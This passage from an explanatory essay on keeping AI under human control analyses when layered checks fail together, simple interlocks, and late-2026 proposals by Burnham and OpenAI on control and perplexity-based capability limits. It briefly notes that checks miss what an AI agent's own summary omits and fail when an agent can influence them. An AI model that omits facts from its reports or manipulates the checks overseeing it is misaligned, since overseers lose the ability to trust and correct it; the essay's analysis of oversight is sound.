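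The user's values don't make every intervention wise, though. An engineer who lengthens a green light to reduce delay can be wrong about the effect, and a simulation could show it. People therefore have a good claim to decide what a system should achieve, even when it is far better than they are at achieving it. They have a weaker claim to decide how it does so, unless the method affects something they value.

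### Who checks the checker?

An automated check can fail, so it needs oversight too. If another program provides that oversight, the same question arises about the second program. How much a second check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

share that both miss = m × s

Here m is the share of harmful actions that the first check misses, and s is the share of those that the second also misses. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, s is 10% and 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second check misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both. If it misses everything the first misses, it catches no additional harmful actions and may make people careless.

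Checks are more likely to fail together when they use the same information. If a traffic detector is faulty, a second program that reads it will approve the same bad signal plan, but one that uses counts from the next intersection could detect the discrepancy. Two checks that rely on an AI agent's own summary of its work will miss whatever the summary omits, though a check that inspects the changed files might find it. Checks are also not independent if the agent can influence both of them.

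Using models from different developers may help less than it seems. AI agents carried out the 2026 meta-analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the figures. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent from a different family of models check a random sample of the work, and the two agents agreed closely. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove accuracy, because models from different families can make similar errors. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each of three stages, so the figures may still contain errors that both agents missed.

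People can provide an independent check if they have separate evidence. In 1980, according to Mitchell and colleagues (2025), US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as a warning against ceding control to machines. But people could correct the error because they had a second source of data. Someone who saw only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it.

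The chain of checks doesn't have to go on forever, because a check can be much simpler than the system it supervises. An intersection with four signal groups, each either green or not, has only 16 possible combinations. An engineer can decide which of them are safe and build a control box that blocks the others, whatever the adaptive software does. The box still needs maintenance, but no further program has to check its decisions.

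Such simple checks work only for dangers that people can define exactly. No list of combinations will show whether a user wanted a file deleted. For questions like this, people have to test the automated check periodically with planted errors and compare its verdicts with what happened. They will still learn little about kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

### What leaders proposed in late 2026

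On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact's four aims are that people can direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts check the developers, and that AI serves the public good.

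The proposal comes closest to defining control in the first of these aims, which combines goals, observation and intervention, much as organic computing does. The aim doesn't specify how quickly people must be able to notice a fault, or whether a company controls 1,000 agents if it samples their work once a day. It also leaves open whether "we" means users, developers or governments, who may want different things. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards, which could fill some of these gaps. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

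On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they cite human control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

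As a yardstick, they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

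In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures on behalf of Anthropic, but wrote that a complete scheme would have to mitigate the drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems or write code, so a model can become more capable while its perplexity stays the same.

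Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of this effect from downloadable models. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose 52% as fast as scores for the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, because companies facing a limit would work harder on other ways to improve their models.

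Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen if one didn't. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This goes too far, because a limit that can move still constrains a company that fails to show adequate safeguards, though only once someone defines "adequate".

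Altman and Brockman's proposal also limits how capable a model is, which is different from how much it may do without human supervision. A model well within the perplexity limit could run on its own with access to a company's payments, while a much more capable one might only answer questions from a researcher who checks every answer.
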